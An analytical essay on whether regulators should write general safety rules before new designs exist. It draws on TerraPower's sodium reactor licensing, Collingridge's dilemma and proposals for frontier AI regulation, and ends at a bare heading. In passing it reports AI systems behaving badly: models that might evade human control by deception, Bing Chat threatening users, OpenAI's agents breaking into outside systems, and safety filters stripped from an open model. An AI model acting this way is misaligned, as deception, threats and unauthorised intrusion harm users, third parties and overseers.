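# Whether general safety rules should be written before a new technology's designs exist

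## What it means to write a safety rule before the designs exist

Regulators control hazardous technologies such as nuclear reactors, airliners and medical devices through general rules that cover a whole class of products and through decisions on single products. When the class is new, a regulator can write the general rule before any developer has submitted a design, or it can examine the first designs one at a time and write the rule from what it learns. Governments have faced this choice with reactors, spacecraft and gene splicing, and they face it now with artificial intelligence.

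TerraPower's power plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming, illustrates the difficulty. In March 2024 the American reactor developer asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, for permission to build it. The NRC had developed its detailed requirements around light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant, but TerraPower's Natrium design uses liquid sodium. One regulation required an analysis of emergency core cooling by a method specific to light-water reactors. In its filing *Regulatory Exemptions* (2024), TerraPower said this analysis "cannot be performed" for its design and asked the NRC to exempt it from that requirement and from parts of three others. According to the NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025), the staff granted three of the four requests, left the other for the operating stage, and added an exemption TerraPower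 had not requested. The Commission authorized the construction permit in March 2026. Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026) reports that construction had begun by late April.

### The terms

A *general rule*, or generic rule, is a binding requirement that applies to every member of a technology class, whatever its design. The emergency-cooling requirement, for example, covered power reactors with construction permits issued after 28 December 1974 and made no exception for reactors that used a coolant other than water.

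A *design review* is a regulator's examination of a particular design, ending in approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. After reviewing Kemmerer, the NRC staff recommended issuing the permit with the condition that the company keep the agency informed of its research on certain unsettled points. One of these is the heat exchangers, in which sodium transfers heat to molten salt. The two substances can react, and the company has not finished designing the equipment that keeps them apart.

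An *exemption* is a regulator's decision that a particular applicant need not meet a requirement. Under US reactor law, an exemption must be lawful, must not create undue risk to public health and safety, and must be consistent with the common defence and security. The applicant must also show a special circumstance, for instance that the plant can achieve the rule's purpose without following the rule. Much of TerraPower's filing therefore argues about what each regulation was meant to achieve.

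Rules also differ in what they specify. A *prescriptive rule* requires a designer to use particular equipment or a particular method; NRC staff (1998) described a prescriptive requirement as one that specifies particular features. A *performance-based rule* sets the safety result and leaves the means to the designer. The glossary entry in the NRC's *Performance-based regulation* refers to "desired, measurable outcomes".

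The US regulation on storing reactor fuel contains both kinds. It lets a plant do without a system for detecting accidental chain reactions if the plant meets certain conditions. One condition caps the fuel's content of uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains fission, at 5 percent by weight. Others concern the result. For fresh fuel in racks flooded with plain water, the ratio of neutrons produced to neutrons absorbed or leaking away must not exceed 0.95 (a chain reaction sustains itself at 1), at 95 percent probability and 95 percent confidence. Natrium's fuel contains as much as nearly 20 percent uranium-235. TerraPower committed to showing that its stored fuel would stay within the limits on the ratio, and argued that this made the 5 percent cap unnecessary. The staff granted an exemption from the cap.

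A rule can include a number without being prescriptive. Proposed US rules for very small reactors set two numerical limits, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026). A reactor would qualify if an accident gave a dose of no more than 1 rem at the site boundary, which is a result, and if it held no more than 10 tonnes of nuclear fuel material, which is a feature. The NRC asked commenters whether a performance-based test should replace the fuel limit.

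A *technology-inclusive rule* has wording that a regulator can apply to designs that work in different ways. The paragraph that caused TerraPower's trouble with emergency cooling opens with such a sentence, which requires the applicant to analyse the plant's structures and systems and assess the risk to the public. A sodium reactor can comply with that, and TerraPower relied on it to show that its core would stay cool. The only sentence TerraPower could not meet was the next one, which named the light-water method. The NRC has since adopted a whole optional technology-inclusive rulebook, Part 53, which the Commission affirmed on 25 March 2026 (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026), three weeks after it cleared Kemmerer under the old rulebook.

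### Two kinds of uncertainty

Advocates of early rules and advocates of early design reviews both say their approach would reduce uncertainty. Both can be right, because they mean different kinds of uncertainty.

*Demand uncertainty*, a developer's doubt about what the regulator will require, is expensive in nuclear power. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) put the cost of an operating licence at many tens of millions of dollars in NRC fees and many hundreds of millions in tests, analyses and paperwork. After spending that money, a developer may still learn that the agency finds some feature unacceptable or wants something costly that nobody had anticipated. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, called regulatory uncertainty a "capital risk", which is how it affects investors (Power Magazine, *NRC Unveils Part 57*, 2026).

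*Fit uncertainty* is doubt about whether a written requirement will suit the designs and hazards that appear. A rule may require something pointless, such as an analysis of emergency coolant injection for a reactor that doesn't inject coolant to remove heat. It may also miss a danger that its writers had no reason to consider. At Kemmerer, the NRC staff placed the greatest areas of uncertainty outside the primary system, and they closely examined fuel handling, sodium fires and reactions between sodium and salt. Rules written for water-cooled plants are unlikely to include good requirements on sodium fires.

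An early rule can lower demand uncertainty but raise fit uncertainty. Under the 5 percent cap, a developer planning to use 4 percent fuel knows its fuel is allowed and can order equipment. But the cap is a bad fit for a developer who later designs a reactor that needs 19 percent fuel. That developer must ask for an exemption and cannot be sure of getting it, so the doubt that the rule had removed returns. The more specific the rule and the earlier it is written, the more designs are likely to need exemptions.

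Vague rules can apply to any design, but they leave licensees unsure what they must do. US radiation rules, for example, have for decades told licensees to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" without specifying how low is low enough. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) reports that when the NRC proposed in July 2026 to replace this standard with explicit numerical limits, officials complained of open-ended, subjective expectations at very low doses. The trade-off between the two uncertainties therefore depends on how detailed a rule is as well as when it is written.

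How much trouble a poorly fitting rule causes depends on how well exemptions work. Nieh has called them "inefficient", "not predictable" and "not clear". Yet Power Magazine's *A Historic First* (2026) reported that the Kemmerer review involved four exemptions and still finished nine months ahead of the staff's first estimate. The official review time of under 18 months, however, leaves out the years of engagement with the agency that, according to TerraPower's chief executive, Chris Levesque, culminated in the 14,000-page application. The company also had the promise of up to $2 billion in federal cost-sharing. A smaller firm with an equally unusual design might have found the same exemptions much harder to manage.

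### What the law allows in the meantime

The harm done by waiting for a rule depends on the *legal default*, meaning what the law allows while no specific rule exists. A reactor may not run until a regulator approves it. Kemmerer has a construction permit, but the NRC (2026) noted when announcing it that the owner would need a separate operating licence before the plant could start. Similarly, an airline may not carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until an aviation authority has certified it. Under this default, waiting for a rule holds back the technology. An unlicensed reactor produces no electricity and exposes nobody to radiation, so the delay harms its investors and the people who would have used the power.

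Most software is under the opposite default and is allowed until someone forbids it, so a company can release a program to millions of users without asking permission. In *When to Regulate AI* (2023), Chesterman described the American approach to AI as market-based, with relatively light regulation sector by sector, and noted that the US National Science and Technology Council argued in 2016 against broad regulation of AI research or practice. If regulators wait to write a safety rule under this default, the product stays in use, restrained only by general law such as liability or discrimination law.

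The default also changes what it means to put designs first. A nuclear regulator that postpones its general rule still examines every reactor before it runs, but a government that postpones a general rule for software has no such examination unless it passes a law to create one. Anyone who cites the reactor record as a reason to wait on software rules therefore has to explain how software would be examined in the meantime.

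### Collingridge's dilemma

Discussions of timing usually go back to David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Croy (1996) lays out the book's argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that it has or will have them and can change the technology to prevent them. In its early years a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects become plain, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

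Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been simple to change how people built and used cars, but impossible to foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Chesterman notes that a British Royal Commission studied the risks of motor vehicles in 1906 and thought the main one was dust. Croy stresses that technologies become harder to control as they come to depend on one another, because changing one then means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds that groups with an interest in keeping a technology gather around it and obstruct control.

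Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting. He advised people to prefer *corrigible* decisions, whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo, and to keep other technical options open. Croy objected that corrigibility costs money, and that someone who can predict nothing cannot tell how much of it is worth paying for. He thought knowledge comes by degrees, because forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the consequences of electric cars than anyone in 1908 could say about those of cars in general.

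That objection seems right, and it matters here because regulators writing rules "before the designs exist" can know very different amounts about the technology. Sodium-cooled reactors had operated long before TerraPower applied. The NRC staff found that earlier plants had demonstrated most of Kemmerer's key features individually, though no plant had combined them all. A regulator writing a rule for sodium reactors in 2024 would have known much more about them than the Royal Commission knew about cars.

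Rules can become hard to change, much as Collingridge said technologies do. Most of the regulation that contains the emergency-cooling requirement has not changed since 1968, according to Power Magazine. The National Academies observed that operators of existing reactors value stable requirements and are wary of sweeping changes, while some developers of new designs want large departures from them. A regulator that acts early to keep a technology under control may therefore leave its successors with a rule that is hard to change.

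### Three positions

Three views on when to write a general safety rule recur across the fields where regulators have faced the question. On the *rule-first* view, a regulator should write a binding general rule before anyone submits a design, so that developers know the target and every product has to meet it before reaching the public. On the *designs-first* view, the regulator should review the first designs individually and base the general rule on what it learns. On the *principles-first* view, the regulator should set broad binding aims at the start and add detailed requirements as designs and evidence come in.

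Collingridge's dilemma does not settle the matter, since rule-first advocates can cite the difficulty of late control and designs-first advocates the difficulty of early prediction. The disagreement comes down to four points:

- whether an early rule really makes approval more predictable for the developers who come after it;
- whether the people writing it can know enough about designs that nobody has yet submitted;
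- what waiting costs, and who pays, which depends heavily on the legal default;
- whether a regulator or legislature can correct an early rule once companies have built their products and plans around it.

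## The case for writing the general rule first

Advocates of writing the rule first argue that regulators already know enough to set some binding requirements, even without knowing what every future design will look like, and that the same requirements will do less good if they arrive after the products. An early statement of this position for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose 24 authors came mostly from universities, think tanks and AI companies. It argued that uncertainty about the best approach "should not impede immediate action", since a regulatory regime takes a long time to set up and AI progresses fast. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, reached much the same judgement in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, conceding that no first step would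 be perfect but arguing that "the greater risk now is waiting too long to take one".

Five arguments support this order, and all of them apply well beyond AI.

### A target before the money is spent

A developer of a hazardous product makes its most expensive decisions early. It picks a coolant, an airframe or a training method, hires people who know that technology and orders equipment to suit it. If the developer doesn't know what a future safety rule will require, it can build in more safety than the rule may demand, or build in less and risk redoing the work. Investors want a higher return for that risk, and some won't invest at all. A published rule lets the developer estimate the cost of compliance before committing money.

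Anderljung and colleagues apply this to AI. They list regulatory uncertainty and the public backlash that follows unmanaged harm among the things that slow innovation. They also want developers to be able to tell, before training begins, whether a planned model will fall under the rule. A compute threshold works well for this because a company knows roughly how many arithmetic operations a training run will use and can compare that figure with a limit such as 10^26. It can't know in advance how the model will score on a test of dangerous abilities.

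But a target helps only if it doesn't change. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the 10^26 figure and required developers of larger models to report their plans and safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A fixed threshold can also go out of date, because developers learn to get more capability from each operation. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability halves every year. After two years, a model just under 10^26 operations will be as capable as one that would have needed 4 × 10^26 at the start, but the rule will not cover it. To cover equally capable models, the regulator would have to lower the limit to 2.5 × 10^25. Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold by a formula tied to new models' benchmark scores. That would keep the threshold matched to the hazard, but a developer planning two years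 ahead would have to guess the scores.

### Changes on paper and changes in finished products

Designers who know a requirement at the start can meet it more cheaply, and sometimes in ways that later become impossible. Changing a drawing takes a designer's time, whereas making the same change after construction means removing finished parts and altering whatever depends on them, while the product earns nothing. Collingridge's dilemma includes this argument for acting early.

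Anderljung and Korinek, who helped write the white paper, make this point about AI in a later article, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), writing that developers "can't simply bolt on safety features after the fact". For example, a developer may need to leave certain material out of the training data so the model never acquires a dangerous capability. A company that learns of this requirement too late must train the model again, and Anderljung and Korinek expected that the computation to train a frontier model would soon cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

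Releasing a model's weights, the numbers set in training that are needed to run it, is even harder to reverse. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for less than $200.

The argument is weaker for a model that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can add a filter or withdraw the model after release. Anderljung and colleagues rely on this when they propose that developers repeat a light risk assessment about every three months and keep the ability to roll a model back at short notice. The cost argument therefore supports early rules on training data and the release of weights more strongly than early rules on filters.

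The argument also assumes the rule-writers choose the right requirement. If they choose a wrong one, every developer builds the mistake in from the start. For example, researchers had wide access to OpenAI's GPT-3 for nine months before anyone discovered how much better it performed when told to think step by step. A safety test written at its release would have underestimated what people could soon do with it.

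### Sunk capital

A strict requirement costs existing businesses nothing if it is written before anyone has invested. Once products are on sale, tighter rules cost the companies selling them money, and employees and customers may take the companies' side. The companies also have revenue to spend on lobbying. A requirement that would have passed earlier without much notice can then take a long fight to pass.

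*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how industries promoted biased science and insisted that nobody yet had enough evidence to act in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. The paper prints three unattributed passages side by side and invites readers to guess their origin. The passages, which sound much alike, come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate, and a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill. The similarity is a fair warning that people can use a demand for evidence to delay action, but it can't show that the 2024 letter was wrong, since someone who honestly finds the evidence thin will use the same words.

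Companies' conduct is better evidence. Anderljung and Korinek predicted that as models grew more expensive, developers would have strong incentives to recover their investment by deploying them widely, even without adequate safeguards. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that over two years each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments. In March 2025, Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* described top AI companies as having moved from "begging for regulation" to promoting growth and competition with China.

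Yet by 2026, two of the leading companies were asking for binding rules, even though far more capital had been sunk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS of state and international approaches up to June 2026, found, however, that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Sunk capital seems to have limited how strict the rules could be without preventing them altogether.

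Waiting can also last longer than anyone intends. In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri (2025) blames a reactive approach for leaving search engines and social media unregulated for decades, and warns of the same outcome for generative AI.

### Open rulemaking and private review

When an American agency makes a rule, it normally publishes a proposal, takes comments from anyone, and issues a final text that binds every applicant. A design review takes place largely between the agency's staff and one company, and much of the technical material may be a trade secret. The staff might accept an argument from one applicant and reject it from a less skilful one, and outsiders would struggle to find out why. A single rulemaking sets the same requirements for everyone. It is also easier for people with little time or money to take part in, since a citizens' group that could never follow twenty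 reviews may manage to comment once on a rule.

Anderljung and colleagues want AI ethics and safety experts, academics and consumer representatives involved in setting standards, and point to existing public comment processes for privacy and cybersecurity. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes to governments that an agency hold all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards, with a right to challenge the agency's remedies in court. Lehane argues that frontier laboratories now largely set their own rules, and that public standards would replace this private governance.

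The contrast is easy to exaggerate. The NRC staff published their case for the Kemmerer permit, including the exemptions, so a review can be open. The people who understand a technology best can also dominate a rulemaking that is formally open to all. Anderljung and colleagues warn that an agency with too little expertise of its own risks *regulatory capture*, in which it comes to serve the firms it oversees. They suggest independent advice and a waiting period before former officials may work for those firms.

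A general rule can still leave some dealings private. Under Anthropic's proposal, an independent evaluator would see a developer's unredacted risk report and have access to its most capable models. The public would see the evaluator's review and a version of the report from which the developer could remove trade secrets and dangerous details.

### Harms too large to learn from by accident

Regulators learn about most products by trial and error. This works when errors are small and found early enough to correct, but it would be a dangerous way to learn about a product whose first serious failure could kill thousands of people. A long run without accidents may even create false confidence. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle Challenger was lost at its tenth launch in 1986, and that its nine earlier successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.

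The size of the possible harm shows only that someone must examine a dangerous product before people use it. Reactors already go through design reviews without any new general rule, but by default the law doesn't require anyone to examine most software. The size of the possible harm is therefore a much stronger reason for an early rule on AI than for one on a new type of reactor.

### The argument for frontier AI

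Anderljung and colleagues confine their proposal to models that could do harm so serious that "ex post remedies will be insufficient". Their examples include models that would let a non-expert make biological weapons, cause catastrophic damage through cyberattacks, or evade human control by deception. They then describe three problems that make waiting for visible harm a poor policy:

- Developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do, and may not notice a dangerous capability even after release.
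- Safeguards on a released model keep failing, because users find new ways round them.
- Capabilities spread fast through open release, imitation or theft.

A regulator might therefore first learn of a dangerous capability after criminals already have a copy of the model. So a rule must apply during development, before anyone knows whether a particular model is dangerous. The paper cites precedents for regulating at that stage. American law requires a special certificate for testing experimental aircraft, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government and accept inspections, even if they never sell anything.

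The 2023 proposal is more cautious than "rules first" suggests. It called for governments to start developing safety standards and collecting information about frontier models immediately, but considered licensing justified only for the riskiest activities, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm. It stated that no broadly capable model yet appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and that acting too early could lock in poor requirements.

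The 2023 paper named cyberattacks as one of AI's dangers in advance, and there is now evidence of that danger. Critics of early AI rules had said that there was no evidence for such fears. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that discussion of AI's added risks still rested on "research questions and hypotheticals". Anthropic says that it disrupted an AI-orchestrated espionage campaign in late 2025, and that its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in operating systems, browsers and other software in 2026. These are the company's own accounts, and they don't show that the paper's other forecasts will come true.

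### Rules that produce evidence

The best recent argument for early AI rules is a reply to calls for "evidence-based AI policy". Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors made a careful version of that call in 2024, writing that policymakers should pursue "highly committal" policy only if the evidence of risk meets a high standard. Casper and colleagues reply that this standard can prevent the evidence from ever appearing, because AI companies hold much of the relevant information and have reasons to keep it to themselves. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, since an opponent may use the document in court.

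The paper distinguishes *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because registration, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection would supply the missing knowledge. If a compute threshold for these rules covers a harmless model by mistake, its developer has to do some unnecessary paperwork.

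Some object that the paperwork would burden developers. Casper and colleagues answer that large companies have already promised to do much of it. Others fear that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that legislators would then be acting on evidence, as the other side asked.

This argument strongly supports an early duty to investigate and disclose risks, but it leaves open whether a government should set binding safety limits before it has seen the systems. Even procedural requirements can be hard to write. A duty to assess the risk of biological weapons, for example, is only as good as the available tests, and in 2023 Anderljung and colleagues found that the field still lacked a robust, comprehensive set of them.

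### The companies' calls of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed duties for AI developers, backed by civil penalties. Covered developers would test their models for four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They would also have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of enactment. The framework offers options for letting an agency stop the deployment of unsafe models, with safeguards such as requiring the agency to go to court first. Quartz (2026) quoted the accompanying call for "more serious and binding regulation of AI".

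OpenAI followed on 9 September, when Lehane asked Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned, with common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting. He said that governments need shared standards for when development should slow or stop, and that time was running out to establish safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* called this a reversal, and noted that OpenAI now endorsed some California bills it had earlier lobbied against. OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems before the call. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, and a settled national rule would presumably please their investors.

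These proposals commit their backers to early rules but so far say little about what developers must achieve. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined the blueprint behind OpenAI's position and found that it specified *preemption*, the power of a federal law to displace state laws, far more fully than measurement methods, thresholds or the bodies that would assess models. A developer could read such a law and still not know what tests its model had to pass. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly complains that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk.

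An early federal rule can also remove existing protection by preempting state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but still thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. Anthropic's position on preemption is narrower than the bill's. It asked Congress to leave state laws alone unless lawmakers passed a rigorous federal law, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards* (2026).

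### Whether early rules favour incumbents

NDTV reports that critics close to the White House accuse the AI companies asking for regulation of seeking rules that would protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller rivals. The suspicion is economically sound, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed, and a company with billions in revenue can easily absorb an expense that could bankrupt a start-up. The firms present when officials write the rule also supply most of the technical advice, and are likely to recommend what they already do. Anderljung and Korinek admit that their own proposals could concentrate the market.

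The usual reply is to exempt small developers. The duties Anthropic proposes would apply only to a company that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company with $400 million in revenue and a $600 million research budget would have none of these duties, however much computation it used. Lehane likewise wants the rules to bind only the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. Anderljung and Korinek would also subsidize smaller developers and use antitrust law against abuses of market power.

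Exempting small developers deals fairly well with the complaint about start-ups, but it weakens the argument from catastrophic harm, because a dangerous model is no safer when its maker is small. Anthropic accepts that training a dangerous model may come to require less computation, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier. If they are right, legislators will have to choose between exempting small developers of capable models and imposing on them the costs that the exemption was meant to spare them.

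Exemptions by size also do nothing for a large newcomer that works differently from the firms already in the market. For example, Anderljung and colleagues recommend that developers be able to roll back a released model. A company that keeps its models on its own servers can easily comply, but one that publishes its weights can't, because it has no way to recall the copies. They acknowledge this and suggest that developers hold back open release until it appears sufficiently safe. If open release of a very capable model is as dangerous as they fear, the requirement protects the public; otherwise it mainly protects companies that sell access to closed models.

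## The case for reviewing real designs first

A regulator who has never examined a new type of product has to guess which of its features will be dangerous. Advocates of reviewing designs first object to turning these guesses into law and would wait to see which features cause problems. The NRC did this in 2007, when it postponed a general rule for new types of reactor until it had a real design to work on.

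### Guesses about hazards

The European Union's AI Act shows how much careful lawmakers can fail to anticipate. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) point out in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that the 2021 draft ran to over 100 pages but never used the words "large language model", "transformer" or "generative". It classed certain uses of AI in education and law enforcement as high-risk, but put no limits on AI agents that act independently. Early American state laws were even narrower. A 2018 California law dealt with undisclosed bots in sales and elections, and a 2019 Illinois law dealt with AI that assesses job interviews. Bryan and Teodoridis explain that policymakers at the time worried mostly about discrimination and surveillance.

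Those laws missed later dangers, but they weren't necessarily wrong about the ones they covered, and a legislature can fill a gap by passing another law. An early rule does more damage if it blocks a remedy. Bryan and Teodoridis give the example of a limit on the size of AI models. They saw growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to understand and to keep in line with their users' intentions. If so, a size limit meant to make AI safer could prevent that improvement. The example is hypothetical. President Biden's compute threshold only triggered a duty to report, so a mistake in it would have done much less harm.

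### Rules built around the first design

In the 1950s researchers were studying dozens of reactor types, with very different fuels, coolants and safety characteristics. By 1962, according to Bryan and Teodoridis, the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety regulation increasingly favoured the same types. Light-water reactors came to dominate nuclear power worldwide, although even then people did not regard them as the most promising design for efficiency or safety. Bryan and Teodoridis blame regulators for relying on what they then knew about each type and neglecting the value of further experiment. They say engineers are only now recovering ideas such as the molten-salt reactor.

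This history is also a problem for the designs-first side. The commission knew some real designs when it adopted its policy, and it favoured the ones it knew best. A regulator that writes a general rule after two or three reviews can easily do the same. In *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption*, Biber and Light advise regulators to stay neutral by default between established firms and innovators, but it is hard to be neutral towards a product nobody has thought of yet. A regulator following the designs-first approach would therefore want to see several dissimilar designs, but waiting for them prolongs demand uncertainty.

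### The cost of a poor fit

An applicant has to show that its design is safe whether or not a general rule exists. If a rule exists but fits the design badly, the applicant also has to argue, requirement by requirement, that it shouldn't have to comply, and it still has no target it can rely on. The Kemmerer review involved four exemptions. If ten developers each needed that many, the agency would have to decide forty requests about requirements it might never have written if it had seen the designs first.

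The delay does the most harm to products that change quickly. Downes recounts in *Fewer, Faster, Smarter* that by the time the Federal Aviation Administration exempted Amazon's test drones from its rules, the design was already obsolete.

Still, a poorly fitting rulebook usually contains many requirements that do fit, and developers can use these as guidance. Without a rulebook, an applicant has to negotiate everything, including the required level of safety. A poorly fitting rulebook is worse than none only if the trouble over exemptions outweighs the guidance from the rest of it.

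### What the first reviews teach

During a review, the regulator sees calculations, drawings and test results that don't exist while a technology is only an idea. At Kemmerer, the NRC staff could see which equipment the company had not finished designing and write a condition about it into the permit. After several reviews, an agency can tell which problems are common to the whole class and which are specific to one company's design, and it can write a general rule about the common ones. By waiting to write the rule, it also keeps what economists call option value, the value of being able to choose later with better information.

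An agency can change its questions from one review to the next much faster than it can amend a rule. John Murray, a software expert at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, described this in the Los Angeles Times' *Medical device software criticized as under-regulated* (2011). He said the way the agency built its review changed "all the time" as the technology changed. But this flexibility makes reviews unpredictable for applicants, and the newspaper reported that the FDA's accelerated approvals were taking substantially longer than they used to.

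The first applicants also spend time and pay fees to teach the regulator much of what it needs to know, while their competitors wait for the clearer rule that results. The federal government had promised TerraPower money to help with such costs. Without a subsidy, a company may well prefer to apply second.

### Relying on liability in the meantime

Advocates of reviewing designs first argue that the public is still protected while a rule is postponed, because courts can already make companies pay for the harm they cause. Bryan and Teodoridis list three ways to control a harmful innovation: restrict it in advance, withdraw it from the market afterwards, or hold its maker liable. All three could in principle give the same result if regulators knew everything. When regulators know little about the risks, liability has the advantage of not requiring anyone to predict the harm, since a court considers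 an injury that has already happened. Bryan and Teodoridis would reserve advance restrictions for harms that are "specific, foreseeable, and preventable".

They admit that liability is hard to set at the right level. An inventor bears the losses from a failed experiment but collects only part of the benefit from a successful one, so heavy liability discourages useful research. With too little liability, companies race to market and leave others to bear the risk. Punishment can also push research in the wrong direction. Suppose there are two ways to build an AI model. One has proved useful but somewhat harmful, and nobody knows much about the other. Heavy damages may drive companies to the unknown method, which could be just as dangerous and less useful.

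Liability also gives companies too little incentive to prevent harms larger than they can pay for. If a company worth $10 billion sells a product with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is 1 percent of $10 billion, or $100 million. Liability would then give it only a hundredth of the incentive it should have to take care. Insurance requirements might narrow the gap, but they require legislation.

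People who favour liability also disagree about who should be liable. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) would generally hold people responsible for harm they do with a general-purpose AI model, and its developer only if the developer was negligent or clearly contributed. This protects researchers who publish their models, but it also gives developers less reason to look for dangers before release.

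### Threats in place of rules: Wu and Cortez

Some agencies want to influence a young industry before anyone is hurt, but have neither a specific rule nor the power to approve products in advance. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, recommended in *Agency Threats* (2011) that these agencies use threats. He meant a warning letter, official speech or private meeting in which an agency indicates what it wants companies to do and gives some warning that it may act if they don't. Reports and statements of opinion don't count as threats.

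Brito (2014) describes Wu's reasoning at length while criticizing it in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*. Wu argued that if an agency makes law for a fast-changing industry, it will probably be stuck for a long time with a requirement based on poorly understood facts, and companies may spend years contesting it in court. If the agency does nothing, the industry's habits and business models may become fixed without any public influence. An agency can issue a threat faster than a rule, and Wu thought it could usually retract a threat that proved unnecessary. He limited this advice to industries with "high uncertainty" and thought such informal methods were much harder to justify in settled ones.

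His main example was a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told internet providers to respect four freedoms of their customers, including the freedom to use the applications they chose. The FCC soon investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls, and the company paid $15,000 and agreed to stop. Technology Liberation Front's *DOT’s Driverless Cars Guidance* (2016) describes a similar approach to driverless cars that the US Department of Transportation took in 2016. The department asked manufacturers to report voluntarily on how they had followed its guidance, and mentioned that it might later make the reports mandatory.

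Brito, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, replied that Wu had overlooked an obvious alternative. An agency that lacks facts can gather them through workshops, an inquiry or a staff investigation, and it can start a rulemaking and abandon it if the evidence turns out to be weak. Brito also argued that a mistaken threat does the same kind of harm as a mistaken rule if companies obey it, and that there is no reason to make threats companies can safely ignore. A company that wants to challenge a threat in court may also find that there is no final decision for a judge to review.

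Events after Powell's speech support part of this criticism. Madison River gave in within a month, but Comcast, a far larger company, fought when the FCC tried to enforce a policy statement based on the same freedoms. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had lacked the authority to do so. A threat may therefore work best against the companies least able to resist it, which aren't always the ones that matter most.

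In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, Cortez (2014) feared that agencies would threaten for too long and regulate too little. He argued that a tentative first response can "calcify" into a weak default that companies and officials come to treat as normal. It may then take a tragedy or some other massive failure to revive interest in regulation.

Cortez's case study was the FDA's treatment of computerized medical devices from about 25 years earlier. The agency already regulated pacemakers and software-controlled X-ray machines strictly. But Washington Technology's *FDA Considers Software Regulation* (1996) reports that a 1989 policy exempted software-driven devices that allowed "competent human intervention" before they affected a patient. In mid-1996 the agency asked for discussions on regulating clinical software, and Miller and Gardner published recommendations from a consortium of professional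 associations that wanted users and vendors to share oversight. Seven years after adopting the policy, the agency was still consulting on the basic question, and computers had changed enormously in that time. Cortez judged that the agency's threats had become "stale and counterproductive".

He contrasted this with the FCC, which also began with threats but later turned them into binding rules. He concluded that agencies should use threats only as a short step towards binding action. If they fear regulating too early, they can experiment with the timing of rules or with methods of enforcement.

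Two agencies are a small sample, and the FCC is an imperfect model. It didn't adopt formal rules until 2010, six years after the speech and only after losing in court. But the FDA case exposes a weakness in the designs-first position. An agency that promises to write a general rule when it knows enough can always delay by saying it needs to know more. A deadline would help, as would a commitment to begin the rule after a certain number of reviews.

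### The argument for frontier AI

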